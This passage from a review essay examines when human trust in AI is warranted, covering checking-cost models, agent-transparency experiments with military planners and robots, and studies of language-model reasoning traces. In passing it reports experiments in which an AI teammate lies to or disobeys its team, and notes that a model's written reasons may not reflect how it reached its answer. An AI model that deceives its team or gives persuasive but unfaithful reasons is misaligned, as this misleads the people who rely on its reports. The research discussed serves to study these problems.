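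Liao and Sundar still see a place for cues, since people can't examine everything. They ask designers to choose warranted cues, which reliably indicate that a system is trustworthy, and expensive cues, which are hard to fake. A developer can add a padlock symbol in a minute, but making a system that withstands an independent attempt to break into it takes much more work.

### When trust is warranted

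Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović and colleagues ask when trust is justified in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that people trust an AI to keep a particular contract, meaning a stated or implied expectation about how it will behave. For example, the AI might be expected to be accurate on a certain kind of image, protect private data, or treat two groups alike. A person trusts the AI to keep a contract if they believe it will and accept the risk that it won't.

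People's trust in an AI is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could test this by making the AI worse at what people trust it to do and seeing whether they trust it less. If their trust stays the same, something else is causing it, perhaps an attractive display.

Warranted trust can come from two sources. Intrinsic trust arises when people can see how the AI reasons and its reasoning fits their idea of good judgment. Extrinsic trust arises from the AI's behaviour, such as its results in a well-designed test. A person can therefore have warranted trust in a system they don't understand, if the test covers what they are trusting it to do.

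By this standard, an explanation of an AI's workings supports trust only if a worse system would have given a worse explanation. A language model's reasoning trace does not meet this standard if the model could write an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. Accuracy, security and bias also fall under separate contracts. An excellent score on ordinary images does not justify believing that the drone will ignore an enemy's signals, or that it will find children as often as adults.

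A security display is informative only if its reading depends on whether the system is secure. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an enemy has hijacked a drone, and the drone's own screen shows a green "secure" light. If an attacker can keep the light green after a hijacking, it will be green whether or not the drone is secure, and the operator should still put the chance at 10%. Now suppose a separate monitor shows green for 95% of secure drones and 20% of hijacked ones. A green light then cuts the chance of a hijacking to about 2%, and a red light raises it to 64%. The two green lights might look identical, so someone who takes any green light as a sign of safety would trust both.

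### When checking pays

The theories so far concern what people believe or feel about a system. In practice, a person with an AI's answer in front of them must decide whether to check it. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *e* the probability that the answer is wrong, and *c* the cost of a check that always catches an error. Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* and avoids the loss. Checking therefore pays when

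*c* < *e* × *L*.

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and each error costs $100, checking an answer is worthwhile when the check costs less than $5. Someone who wrongly believes that the AI is wrong 1% of the time will check only when it costs less than $1. If a check costs $3, this person accepts every answer and loses $5 per answer on average, $2 more than if they had checked every one.

Lee and See similarly describe a sensible operator who monitors a system just often enough to balance the effort of monitoring against the probability of failure. Accepting some errors can then be the right policy, so a missed error does not prove that someone trusted the system too much.

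Transparency can change both the error rate *e* that people believe an AI has and the effort *c* of checking its answers. People check more only if *c* falls by a larger proportion than the believed *e*. Suppose a check counts as 8 on a scale where a missed error counts as 100. Someone who correctly believes that the error rate is 5% won't check, because the expected loss from not checking is only 5. An explanation then cuts the effort of checking to 3, which would make checking worthwhile if the person still believed the error rate was 5%. But the explanation sounds so convincing that they now believe it is 2%, which lowers the expected loss to 2 in their eyes, so they still accept every answer. They trust the AI more and could check it more easily, but they catch no more of its mistakes than before.

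The most useful information helps people decide which answers to check. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time overall, and a display sorts its answers into two groups, with a 1% error rate in four-fifths of cases and a 21% error rate in the rest. If checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 3%, people need to check only the riskier group.

| What the person believes | What they check | Average cost per answer |
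|---|---|---|
| The AI errs 1% of the time (false) | Nothing | 5.0 |
| The AI errs 5% of the time (true) | Everything | 3.0 |
| Errors are mostly in one-fifth of the answers (true) | Only that fifth | 1.4 |

Knowing about bias or an attack can help people sort cases in the same way. Take the drone that misses 5% of adults and 40% of children, and suppose that missing someone is a loss of 100 and a second search is a loss of 20. An operator who knows only the average miss rate of 8.5% will never think a second search worthwhile. One who knows about the bias will search again only where a child is likely to be. An attack instead raises *e* suddenly. If it goes from 5% to 50%, an operator who loses 8 on each check should begin checking at once. One who doesn't know about the attack will go on accepting answers and lose an average of 50 on each.

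The rule assumes that a check always catches the error. If it catches only a share *d* of errors, the condition becomes *c* < *d* × *e* × *L*. The National Academies committee cites an argument that calibrated trust makes no difference when a person and an AI perform very similarly. In terms of the rule, a person who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI has a very low *d*. An explanation might raise *d* by showing the person the evidence, or lower it by making the AI's mistake more convincing.

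The other assumption is that *c* is easy to know, but *c* includes the work that a person neglects while checking. Lee and See report that operators with several duties missed failures in a highly reliable system, whereas people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. For the same reason, it can make sense for a person to rely on an AI that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important.

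### When developers respond to checking

The checking rule treats the error rate as fixed. But developers decide how much to spend on making a system safe, and their choice may depend on whether anyone checks it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this with game theory in *Trust or Check?*. They define trust as monitoring an AI less often. Lee and See would call this reliance, and Mayer and his colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk.

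In the model, developers make either safe systems, which cost more to build, or unsafe ones, for which they face a penalty. Some users always adopt the system and some never do. Others check it every round and stop using it when they find it unsafe. Two other cautious types adjust to experience. One checks every round until it has seen three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. The other gives up on a developer after three unsafe rounds and checks again only occasionally. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies earn more.

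The same rule for checking follows from the model's payoffs. In the main simulations, a user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 per round from an unsafe one. Interactions last 10 rounds, and a user who checks stops after one unsafe round, which saves an average of 0.72 per round. Checking every round therefore beats always adopting when the cost of a check is below 0.72 times the share of unsafe developers. If a check costs 0.5, constant checking is better only when more than 69% of developers are unsafe, and if a check costs 1, it is never better.

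In the same simulations, the developer of a safe system earns 3.5 per round from each user who adopts it. The developer of an unsafe system earns 3.9 from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from a user who does. If everyone is willing to adopt, a safe system earns more than an unsafe one once about 11% of users check. The other users can then adopt without checking and still get a safe system. Their trust is based on other people's checks, much like the extrinsic trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe.

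This protection can undermine itself, because when almost all developers are safe, checking is a waste of money for any one user, so people stop. Once too few users check, unsafe systems become profitable again. When checks cost 0.5, the simulated population repeated this cycle, and developers switched back and forth between safe and unsafe systems. When checks were cheap, developers settled on safe systems. When checks cost 1, most users at first adopted systems without checking, developers took advantage, and eventually hardly anyone used the systems.

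Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that people use widely, and safe systems that people use widely. The last is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of a safe one. They conclude that governments should keep penalties high enough and make checking easy, for example through accessible audits and standard documentation.

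The exact thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. When the simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of by copying each other, safe systems survived higher checking costs, because a few cautious users always remained. The model also leaves out reassuring but misleading reports, a problem that the other theories emphasise. Its users learn the truth whenever they check, and transparency only lowers the cost of checking. They check whether a developer behaves safely over repeated rounds rather than checking single answers, so the model is a better guide to public information about security and bias than to explanations of individual decisions.

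### Where the theories predict opposite results

The same piece of information can plausibly raise trust or lower it, depending on which mechanism is at work.

| What people learn | Why trust might rise | Why trust might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a particular answer | The reasons make the AI look competent | The reasons expose a mistake |
| A known bias or weakness | People can work around it, and admitting it suggests honest makers | The AI performs worse than people had assumed |
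| Strong protection against attack | A hijacking is less likely | The news brings hijacking to mind |
| Strict outside control of the AI | The AI has less room to do harm | People credit good behaviour to the controls instead of the AI |

The last row comes from Mayer and his colleagues, who argue that strong control systems can stop trust from developing between people. If this also applies to machines, people might rely more on an AI with many safeguards without trusting it more. A questionnaire about trust and a record of what people accept from the AI would then give different results.

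Learning that an AI is biased can make the same person trust it more on some cases and less on others. Someone who assumed that an AI errs 5% of the time on every case, and then learns that its errors are concentrated in one-fifth of cases, should trust it less on that fifth and more on the rest. Whether they report more or less trust on average depends on which cases come to mind when a researcher asks. People harmed by the bias may also object to it on principle, and trust the AI less even on tasks where it treats them well.

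The theories differ most over wrong answers that come with explanations. If people weigh an explanation carefully, it should help them reject an answer when the reasoning is visibly poor, so they would accept fewer wrong answers and perhaps more right ones. If they treat it as a cue to trust the answer, they should accept more of both. People in a hurry should rely more on cues. An experimenter can therefore tell the mechanisms apart by attaching explanations to both right and wrong answers and giving some participants too little time to read them. If explanations lead hurried participants to accept more wrong answers and those with plenty of time to accept fewer, both mechanisms are at work.

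## What happens when an AI teammate shows its plans, reasons and uncertainty?

Military laboratories have run many of the experiments on this question, because armed forces want one person to manage several unmanned vehicles at once. With enough automation, one operator can handle about four or five, according to *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017). The operator then mostly supervises software agents and has to notice when one recommends a bad plan. Experimenters vary how much the agent shows, and record which recommendations people accept and how much they say they trust the agent.

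### The three levels of the SAT model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a guide to what an agent should show the people who work with it. They based it on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Each level of the model supports one of these parts. The examples in the table come from an experiment by Kimberly Stowers and colleagues, in which an agent plans missions for unmanned vehicles.

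| SAT level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | The agent recommends sending two vehicles, Hawk and Panther. |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians. |
| 3 | The outcomes it expects, its chances of success and its uncertainty | Hawk should arrive first, but it is uncertain how long the search will take. |

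The model also uses Lee and See's three bases for trust. For example, an agent's purpose and current performance appear at level 1, and its past record can appear at level 2 or 3.

Chen's team suggested that a person does not always need all three levels. Someone with only seconds to decide might manage with the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review of the first five studies, Bhaskara (2017) noted that nobody had tested this suggestion. Bhaskara also found that experimenters interpreted the highest level differently. Some showed expected outcomes, some uncertainty, and some both, so two displays with the same label could contain quite different information.

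### Catching a planner's mistakes

The best-known test of the model is a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues. College students defended a base with unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. The students also received messages about patrols, vehicles and the commander's wishes, only some of which were relevant. Plan B was better about one time in three, because of outside information such as a change in what the commander wanted.

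The agent's display had three versions. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage, in a text box and a chart. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty through faded parts of the chart, faded vehicle icons and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement at each step. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, assuming for the last row that the agent was wrong in exactly a third of missions.

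| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Gap between accepting right and wrong recommendations | 31 points | 54 points | 70 points |
| Good decisions overall | 69% | 80% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plan made the right choice barely more often than the 67% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. Seeing the reasons helped them accept good recommendations (up 11 points) and reject bad ones (up 12 points). Seeing the uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good recommendations (up 2 points, not statistically significant), but they rejected bad ones much more often (up 14 points). If they had taken the extra information as just a sign that the agent was competent, they would also have accepted more of its bad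 recommendations.

The students took no longer to decide and reported no greater workload with the fuller displays. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a redesigned display that separated expected outcomes from uncertainty. Performance was again best with the most information, but this time people took longer to decide.

Chan points out that Mercado's students could not reject both plans or change either one. Rejecting Plan A meant taking Plan B, so someone tossing a coin would have "correctly rejected" about half of the bad recommendations. The rate with the simplest display was 55%, which is close to chance.

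The set-up also made the agent's errors unusually easy to catch. Its recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. A student who knew that the commander now cared most about speed could see that the agent had prioritized something else. Mercado's results therefore apply to cases where the agent's reasons are accurate and the person has information the agent lacks.

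Later experiments with similar tasks mostly match Mercado's results on decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people had to choose the best vehicle for each mission with help from an adviser that was right 75% of the time. They used its advice more accurately when the display showed how it had made its calculations, but information about its confidence did not help. Uncertainty information did help in Mercado's experiment, perhaps because a remark about fog shows people what to check, while a confidence rating shows only that something may be wrong.

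The improvement in these experiments is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* based its planned sample of 73 students on an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, taken from the same team's earlier comparisons of low and high transparency. With an effect of that size, many people would still decide no better with more information. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically makes people's use of advice more accurate, but that some studies found no benefit and others found worse decisions because people became more inclined to agree with the advice.

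### When one more detail made people complacent

Julia Wright and colleagues found both a benefit and a harm within a single experiment. Participants guided a convoy of vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from their commanders. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route, and its messages came in three versions:

- The shortest only recommended the change.
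- A longer one added the reason, such as dense fog ahead.
- The longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

People who saw the reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. The two groups rejected good recommendations equally often, so the reason helped people catch mistakes without making them suspicious of every recommendation. When people also saw the age of the report, they accepted about as many bad recommendations as people who saw no reason.

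An hour-old report might mean that the fog has gone, or that it has had time to thicken. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, think this ambiguity may explain the harm. Participants were busy and may have gone along with the agent when they could not easily interpret the message. If so, a clearer message might have helped.

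In that experiment, participants knew about their original route but had no information about the proposed one. In a second experiment they had information on both, and the benefit of reasons largely disappeared, while their effect depended more on who was reading them. People who scored low on a complacency questionnaire did as well as high scorers when the agent gave no reasons, but better when it did, mainly because reasons seemed to make high scorers do worse. People who can already see both routes have less to learn from the agent, so its reasons may mostly give them another excuse not to check the routes themselves.

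### Why reported trust and good decisions came apart

Experimenters usually measured people's trust with a questionnaire after each version of the display. Several used forms of the Trust in Automation Scale, which Mercado's team adapted to include separate questions about how the agent analysed information and how it chose what to recommend.

Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues measured trust in a different kind of teammate, a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through a small panel of icons. The icons showed what the robot was doing, the main reason for its choices (such as saving time or fuel) and what it predicted would happen to its supplies. A fourth version of the panel also showed uncertainty, for instance with a wide, faint halo around a hazard whose exact position was unclear.

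| Experiment | What people rated | Display that earned the most trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado | How the agent analysed information | No difference |
| Mercado | The agent's recommendations | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
| Selkowitz | The robot | Plans, reasons and expected outcomes, without uncertainty |
| Stowers | How the agent analysed information | Everything, including uncertainty |
| Stowers | The agent's decisions | Plans, reasons and expected outcomes, without uncertainty |
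| Wright | RoboLeader | Recommendation, reason and age of the report |

The table exaggerates some of the differences. Selkowitz's participants reported slightly less trust when the panel included uncertainty, but the drop was not statistically significant. In Mercado's experiment, trust in the recommendations was clearly higher with the fullest display than with the simplest, but trust with the middle display did not differ significantly from trust with either of the others.

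Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) reviewed two such experiments in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* and found that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display included uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may still be useful. A warning about fog, for example, is a reason to trust one recommendation less, but it can also lead people to trust the agent more in general, because they see that it flags the cases where it may fail. If both effects occur, average trust may hardly change while people become better at telling good advice from bad. A designer who judged the displays by average trust alone would then see no reason to include uncertainty.

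Wright's study illustrates the danger of that approach even better. Participants reported the least trust in RoboLeader, and caught the most mistakes, when it gave the reason without the age of the report. They reported the most trust when the message included that confusing detail. The trend was weak, with a *p*-value of 0.046, but a designer who wanted to maximise trust would have chosen the worse message.

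People can also understand an agent better without trusting it more. Selkowitz's team paused the simulation at intervals and asked people questions about the robot. Those who could see the outcomes it expected understood its reasons and predicted its next actions better than those who saw only its plans and reasons. All the groups knew equally well what it was doing at that moment. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well did not improve their answers further.

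### Trust from reliability and trust from transparency

An agent can also earn trust by being right, but this seems to affect people's behaviour differently from trust based on transparency. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. When people's trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability, they relied on it more and rejected fewer of its recommendations overall. When it came mainly from transparency, they correctly rejected more bad recommendations and did better at the task. This fits Lee and See's point that understanding how a system works helps people judge its failures in a way that a good record alone does not.

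But transparency cannot make up for poor performance. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which people rated an unreliable robot as less intelligent, likable and safe than a reliable one. Greater transparency raised their trust only in the robot's ability to collect or filter information. This limited effect is arguably appropriate, because a robot's reasons can show that it gathered the right facts even when it then acts on them wrongly.

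### What 17 experiments found about performance, workload and awareness

Extra information could help people judge an agent but leave them too busy to do the rest of their job. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, systematically reviewed research on safety-critical work to see whether this happens. They found 1,714 records, of which 17 experiments met their criteria. About half were military, and the others were in areas such as driving, civil aviation and nuclear power.

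Results depended on what people had to do with the agent.

| Task | Experiments | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | No change | Usually more accurate decisions, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in when necessary | 5 | Lower in most | Usually faster responses and better results |
| Only watch the agent | 6 | Mixed | Hardly measured |

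Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. One recorded longer eye fixations on the display, and the other gave people more text to read. In the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. Some of this variation may come from the measures, since in one experiment transparency improved people's scores on a test of what they knew about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness.

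The review includes a series of experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators in a nuclear control room simulator. In two of them, the automation either displayed its actions next to the components it was acting on or reported them aloud. Operators responded faster to problems, detected more of them and reported less workload. In a third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and displayed its activities on separate screens. The extra screens did not improve results, and operators noticed fewer irregularities in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew operators' attention away from the plant, even though the information on them was relevant.

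Four of the 17 experiments used people with experience of the task, and two of those studied ordinary drivers. Most of the others recruited students or local residents, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Students with no stake in a mission may read an agent's reasons more patiently than a tired operator would, or less carefully than a professional accountable for the outcome. The review also left out trust, so its broadly positive findings on how well people worked with an agent cannot establish whether they trusted it more.

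### Transparency in both directions

In most of these experiments, the agent gave people information, and they could only accept or reject its advice. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that a teammate needs to do more than this. In 2018 they extended the SAT model so that the person and the agent share their goals, reasons and expectations with each other, and both make clear who is responsible for which part of a shared task.

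They also extended the SAT model to describe how an agent's information changes over a mission, and called this version the Dynamic SAT model. Suppose a vehicle can travel to a tree or to a road sign, and chooses the tree. Its plan now determines which obstacles matter and what it expects to happen. If something blocks the way, its expectations change, and it may revise its reasoning or choose the sign instead. A display that explained only the original choice would soon be out of date.

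An agent might plan a route under three constraints when its human teammate knows from an intelligence report that one no longer applies. If the agent displays its constraints, the person can tell it to ignore that one and make a new plan. The students in Mercado's experiment often had such information, but could use it only to choose Plan B. With two-way transparency, they could have told the agent that the commander's wishes had changed and asked for a better Plan A. Experimenters would then have to count corrections as well as acceptances and rejections, since someone who corrects a plan before accepting it is neither over-relying on the agent nor distrusting it.

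The 2018 article proposes this extension but does not test it. The supply robot's display of what it thought the soldiers were doing was a step in that direction, but participants could not correct it. The article notes that adding a chat box to the planning task would require either extensive training for people or an agent that understood ordinary language. Large language models have since made such an agent practical, though the reasons they write may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

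*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen's (2026) Delft dissertation, separates disclosing information from clarifying it, much as the National Academies committee separates live displays from explanations. In simulated missions, the effects of both depended on how much the person and the agent needed each other to complete the task. Verhagen also found early evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an agent. For example, a person who lifts an obstacle together with a robot sees what it can manage, and may learn more from this than from reading the robot's description of its abilities.

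In the most practical part of the dissertation, Verhagen built a firefighting robot that proposes where to go next, explains why and then drives there by itself. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is hard in smoke. The robot navigated with real software, unlike the preset agents in many laboratory studies, but Verhagen concludes that users still need training and that the system needs refinement and better software. Studies of working agents may therefore produce messier results than simulations. For example, people may lose trust in a real robot because it drives badly, which no display can fix.

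### Teams of several people, and teammates that misbehave

An agent's transparency can also affect how the people in a team get on with each other. Eloy and colleagues put 38 students in 19 teams, each with two people and one agent. The teams studied past crimes in Denver and placed markers on a shared map to show where police resources should go. Each person could see different categories of crime, so they had to exchange information. The agent placed markers too, and either person could move them.

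The experimenters varied how reliable the agent was and how much it explained. Both affected trust in the agent, and the explanations did not make the task more mentally demanding. When the agent communicated less, the two people also trusted each other less and the team became less cohesive. Someone who does not understand why a marker has moved may doubt their human partner as well as the agent. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 19 teams, but experiments with one person and one agent could not have detected it.

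Eloy's team also used scalp sensors to estimate blood oxygen in the brain. A region that researchers associate with judging other people's intentions became more active while participants assessed the agent's explanations. This fits the idea that people treat an explanation partly as evidence of what an agent is trying to do, though activity in that region can have other causes.

In an online experiment with 156 participants, Rui Zhang and colleagues studied how people react when an AI teammate explains why it did something its colleagues did not want (*I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, 2024). Explanations raised trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but lowered trust in one that had lied.

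The theory of Mayer and colleagues suggests why. An AI that disobeys may have had a good reason, such as keeping someone safe, and explaining it can show both competence and good intentions. Explaining a lie confirms that the AI deceived its teammates, which damages their belief in its integrity and gives them reason to doubt the explanation too. Lower trust is therefore not necessarily a failure of transparency, since people probably should trust an AI less once they know it is willing to lie to its team.

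Beau Schelble and colleagues studied a similar problem over a longer period in *Towards Ethical AI*. Forty teams of two people and an autonomous teammate completed three simulated missions. In each mission the autonomous teammate acted either ethically or unethically, and then apologised or denied responsibility. Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it less and trusted the team as a whole less. Their scores did not suffer, so people evidently did not judge the AI by results alone. Neither apologies nor denials restored their trust. An apology gives little information about whether the AI will behave differently next time, so it may have been reasonable for them not to change their minds.

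A researcher played the autonomous teammate in Schelble's experiment. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets experimenters control exactly when an AI misbehaves, which would be difficult with a real one. It shows how people respond to something they believe to be an AI, but not how often real systems would behave that way or whether they would explain themselves as clearly. Mercado's planning agent was also simulated, but by a computer. Terry and colleagues studied a real agent working with real colleagues at a technology company, but did not vary its transparency under controlled conditions.

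### Before, during or after the task

The SAT experiments mostly tested information that people read while making a decision. Christopher Miller, whose work Eloy and colleagues discuss, argues that an agent should avoid adding unnecessary work while a team is in action and save complex explanations for other times, such as a review after the mission.

Information that people can absorb quickly seems to work well during a task. Kunze and colleagues, for instance, used a simulated heartbeat to show how certain a self-driving system was. Drivers with this display took over the car significantly faster before a collision than drivers without it. Few drivers could have used a written account of the system's sensors in time, though it might have contained more information.

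More detailed displays can slow people down. Tove Helldin and colleagues found that showing people the reasoning of an automated target-identification system improved their performance but increased their workload and decision time. Participants thought more training with the system would make them better and faster. Training could teach people what the symbols mean and which kinds of error to expect, so the live display could show only what is different about the current case.

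Mercado's results give a rough estimate of how much reading time is worthwhile. If the agent is wrong a third of the time and all mistakes are equally harmful, showing its reasons prevents about 11 mistakes per 100 decisions, and also showing its uncertainty prevents another 6. Reading about the uncertainty is therefore worthwhile if the harm from the extra reading time is less than 6% of the harm from a mistake. If the agent were right 95% of the time and people responded to its displays in the same way, showing uncertainty would prevent fewer than 3 additional mistakes per 100 decisions. For such an agent, it may be better to show uncertainty only when it is unusually high, provided the agent can reliably identify those cases.

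Explanations after a mission let operators compare missions and find patterns that no single explanation during a mission could reveal. An operator reviewing 50 missions might discover that most of an agent's bad plans came after the commander changed the objective, and would know to check for that in the next mission.

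## Does seeing a language model's reasoning help people trust the right answers?

The agents in the military experiments gave accurate reasons even for bad recommendations, because the experimenters controlled both. A language model generates its own reasons, which can be as wrong as its answer, and it can argue fluently for either a right or a wrong answer.

Alongside a model's answer, people may see its reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to argue for the answer, or links to outside sources. Few people see complete traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

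### When people know something the AI does not

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then predicted whether an employer would hire each of 40 new candidates. For the first 20 candidates, they saw the same education and experience ratings as the AI. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns in person. The experimenters told participants that the AI never had this rating. The formula that determined the right answers gave personality more weight than either education or experience.

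People first made their own prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct choice. One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group watched a short passage of reasoning appear word by word, and a third saw a longer one that reached the same recommendation in three different ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
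|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Agreeing with the AI more often made sense for the first 20 candidates, because it predicted better than people who had the same information. For the other 20, people who used the personality rating could predict better than the AI, but those who saw its reasoning agreed with it in about four more decisions per 100. Longer reasoning did not increase agreement further, although older research on persuasion suggests that longer arguments are more convincing.

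Chen, Gao and Liang describe higher agreement as higher trust, but people can agree with bad advice as well as good, so the accuracy figures are more informative. The gain in accuracy is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy. If seeing the reasoning made people more accurate in the first half, the gain would shrink even if second-half accuracy stayed the same. The loss of 2 or 3 points therefore may not equal the harm that reasoning did to decisions in the second half.

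Seeing the agent's reasons did help students reject bad plans in Mercado's experiment, where they could tell from the reasons if it had prioritised the wrong thing. In the hiring task, people already knew exactly what the AI had left out. They could learn little more about when it was wrong from its reasoning about education and experience, which may only have made an incomplete recommendation sound better.

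### When people cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues studied people who knew too little to check the AI's work. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

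There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace
- a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by a different model, of why the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
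|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust" compared with the answer alone, and that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support either claim. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table), and by that measure the answer-only group did worst. They attribute that group's poor result to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. But the other groups had limited knowledge too, so the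 more natural reading is that every kind of explanation helped.

The share of wrong answers that people accepted also gives little support to the headline claim. Only the one-sided explanation raised that share, by about 4 percentage points. People accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate with the trace as with the answer alone, but they accepted many more right answers with the trace.

The paper's precision and recall figures offer a cross-check. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is

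recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

This gives about 53% for the answer alone (60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3), 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the arguments on both sides. The trace now looks slightly worse than the answer alone instead of slightly better. Because the direction of the difference depends on the method of calculation, it cannot show that traces lead people to accept more errors.

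Chance could account for most of these differences. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point benefit from showing both sides could easily be luck. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results. The best-supported effect is that people accepted more right answers when they saw the trace, 75% against 60%.

Even the one-sided explanation improved judgments overall, leading people to accept about 14 more of every 100 right answers and 4 more of every 100 wrong ones. When half of an AI's answers are wrong, the explanation is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which might well be the case on a hospital ward.

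An unconvincing trace may be a useful warning that the AI's answer is wrong. When people said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they said that it had not helped, they judged only 36% correct, and 67% of their judgments were right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This does not establish that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because a general tendency to accept more advice could also produce a clear increase for right answers and an unclear one for wrong answers.

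### The flaws people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reasoning to find out whether people examine it at all. Each of their 800 participants judged one item, which consisted of an image with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, while the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

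Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

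Trust fell when the reasoning got worse, so it was at least partly warranted by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. But missing steps lowered trust much less than the other flaws did, and most people did not notice them. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that six models had produced themselves, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of it. Some of these gaps may have been harmless, since people often leave out what seems too obvious to mention.

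People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who spotted one rated their trust at 1.99. Finding an error may have lowered their trust, or people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for errors. The experiment cannot separate the two. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), so many people may have judged the system mainly by whether they agreed with its verdict.

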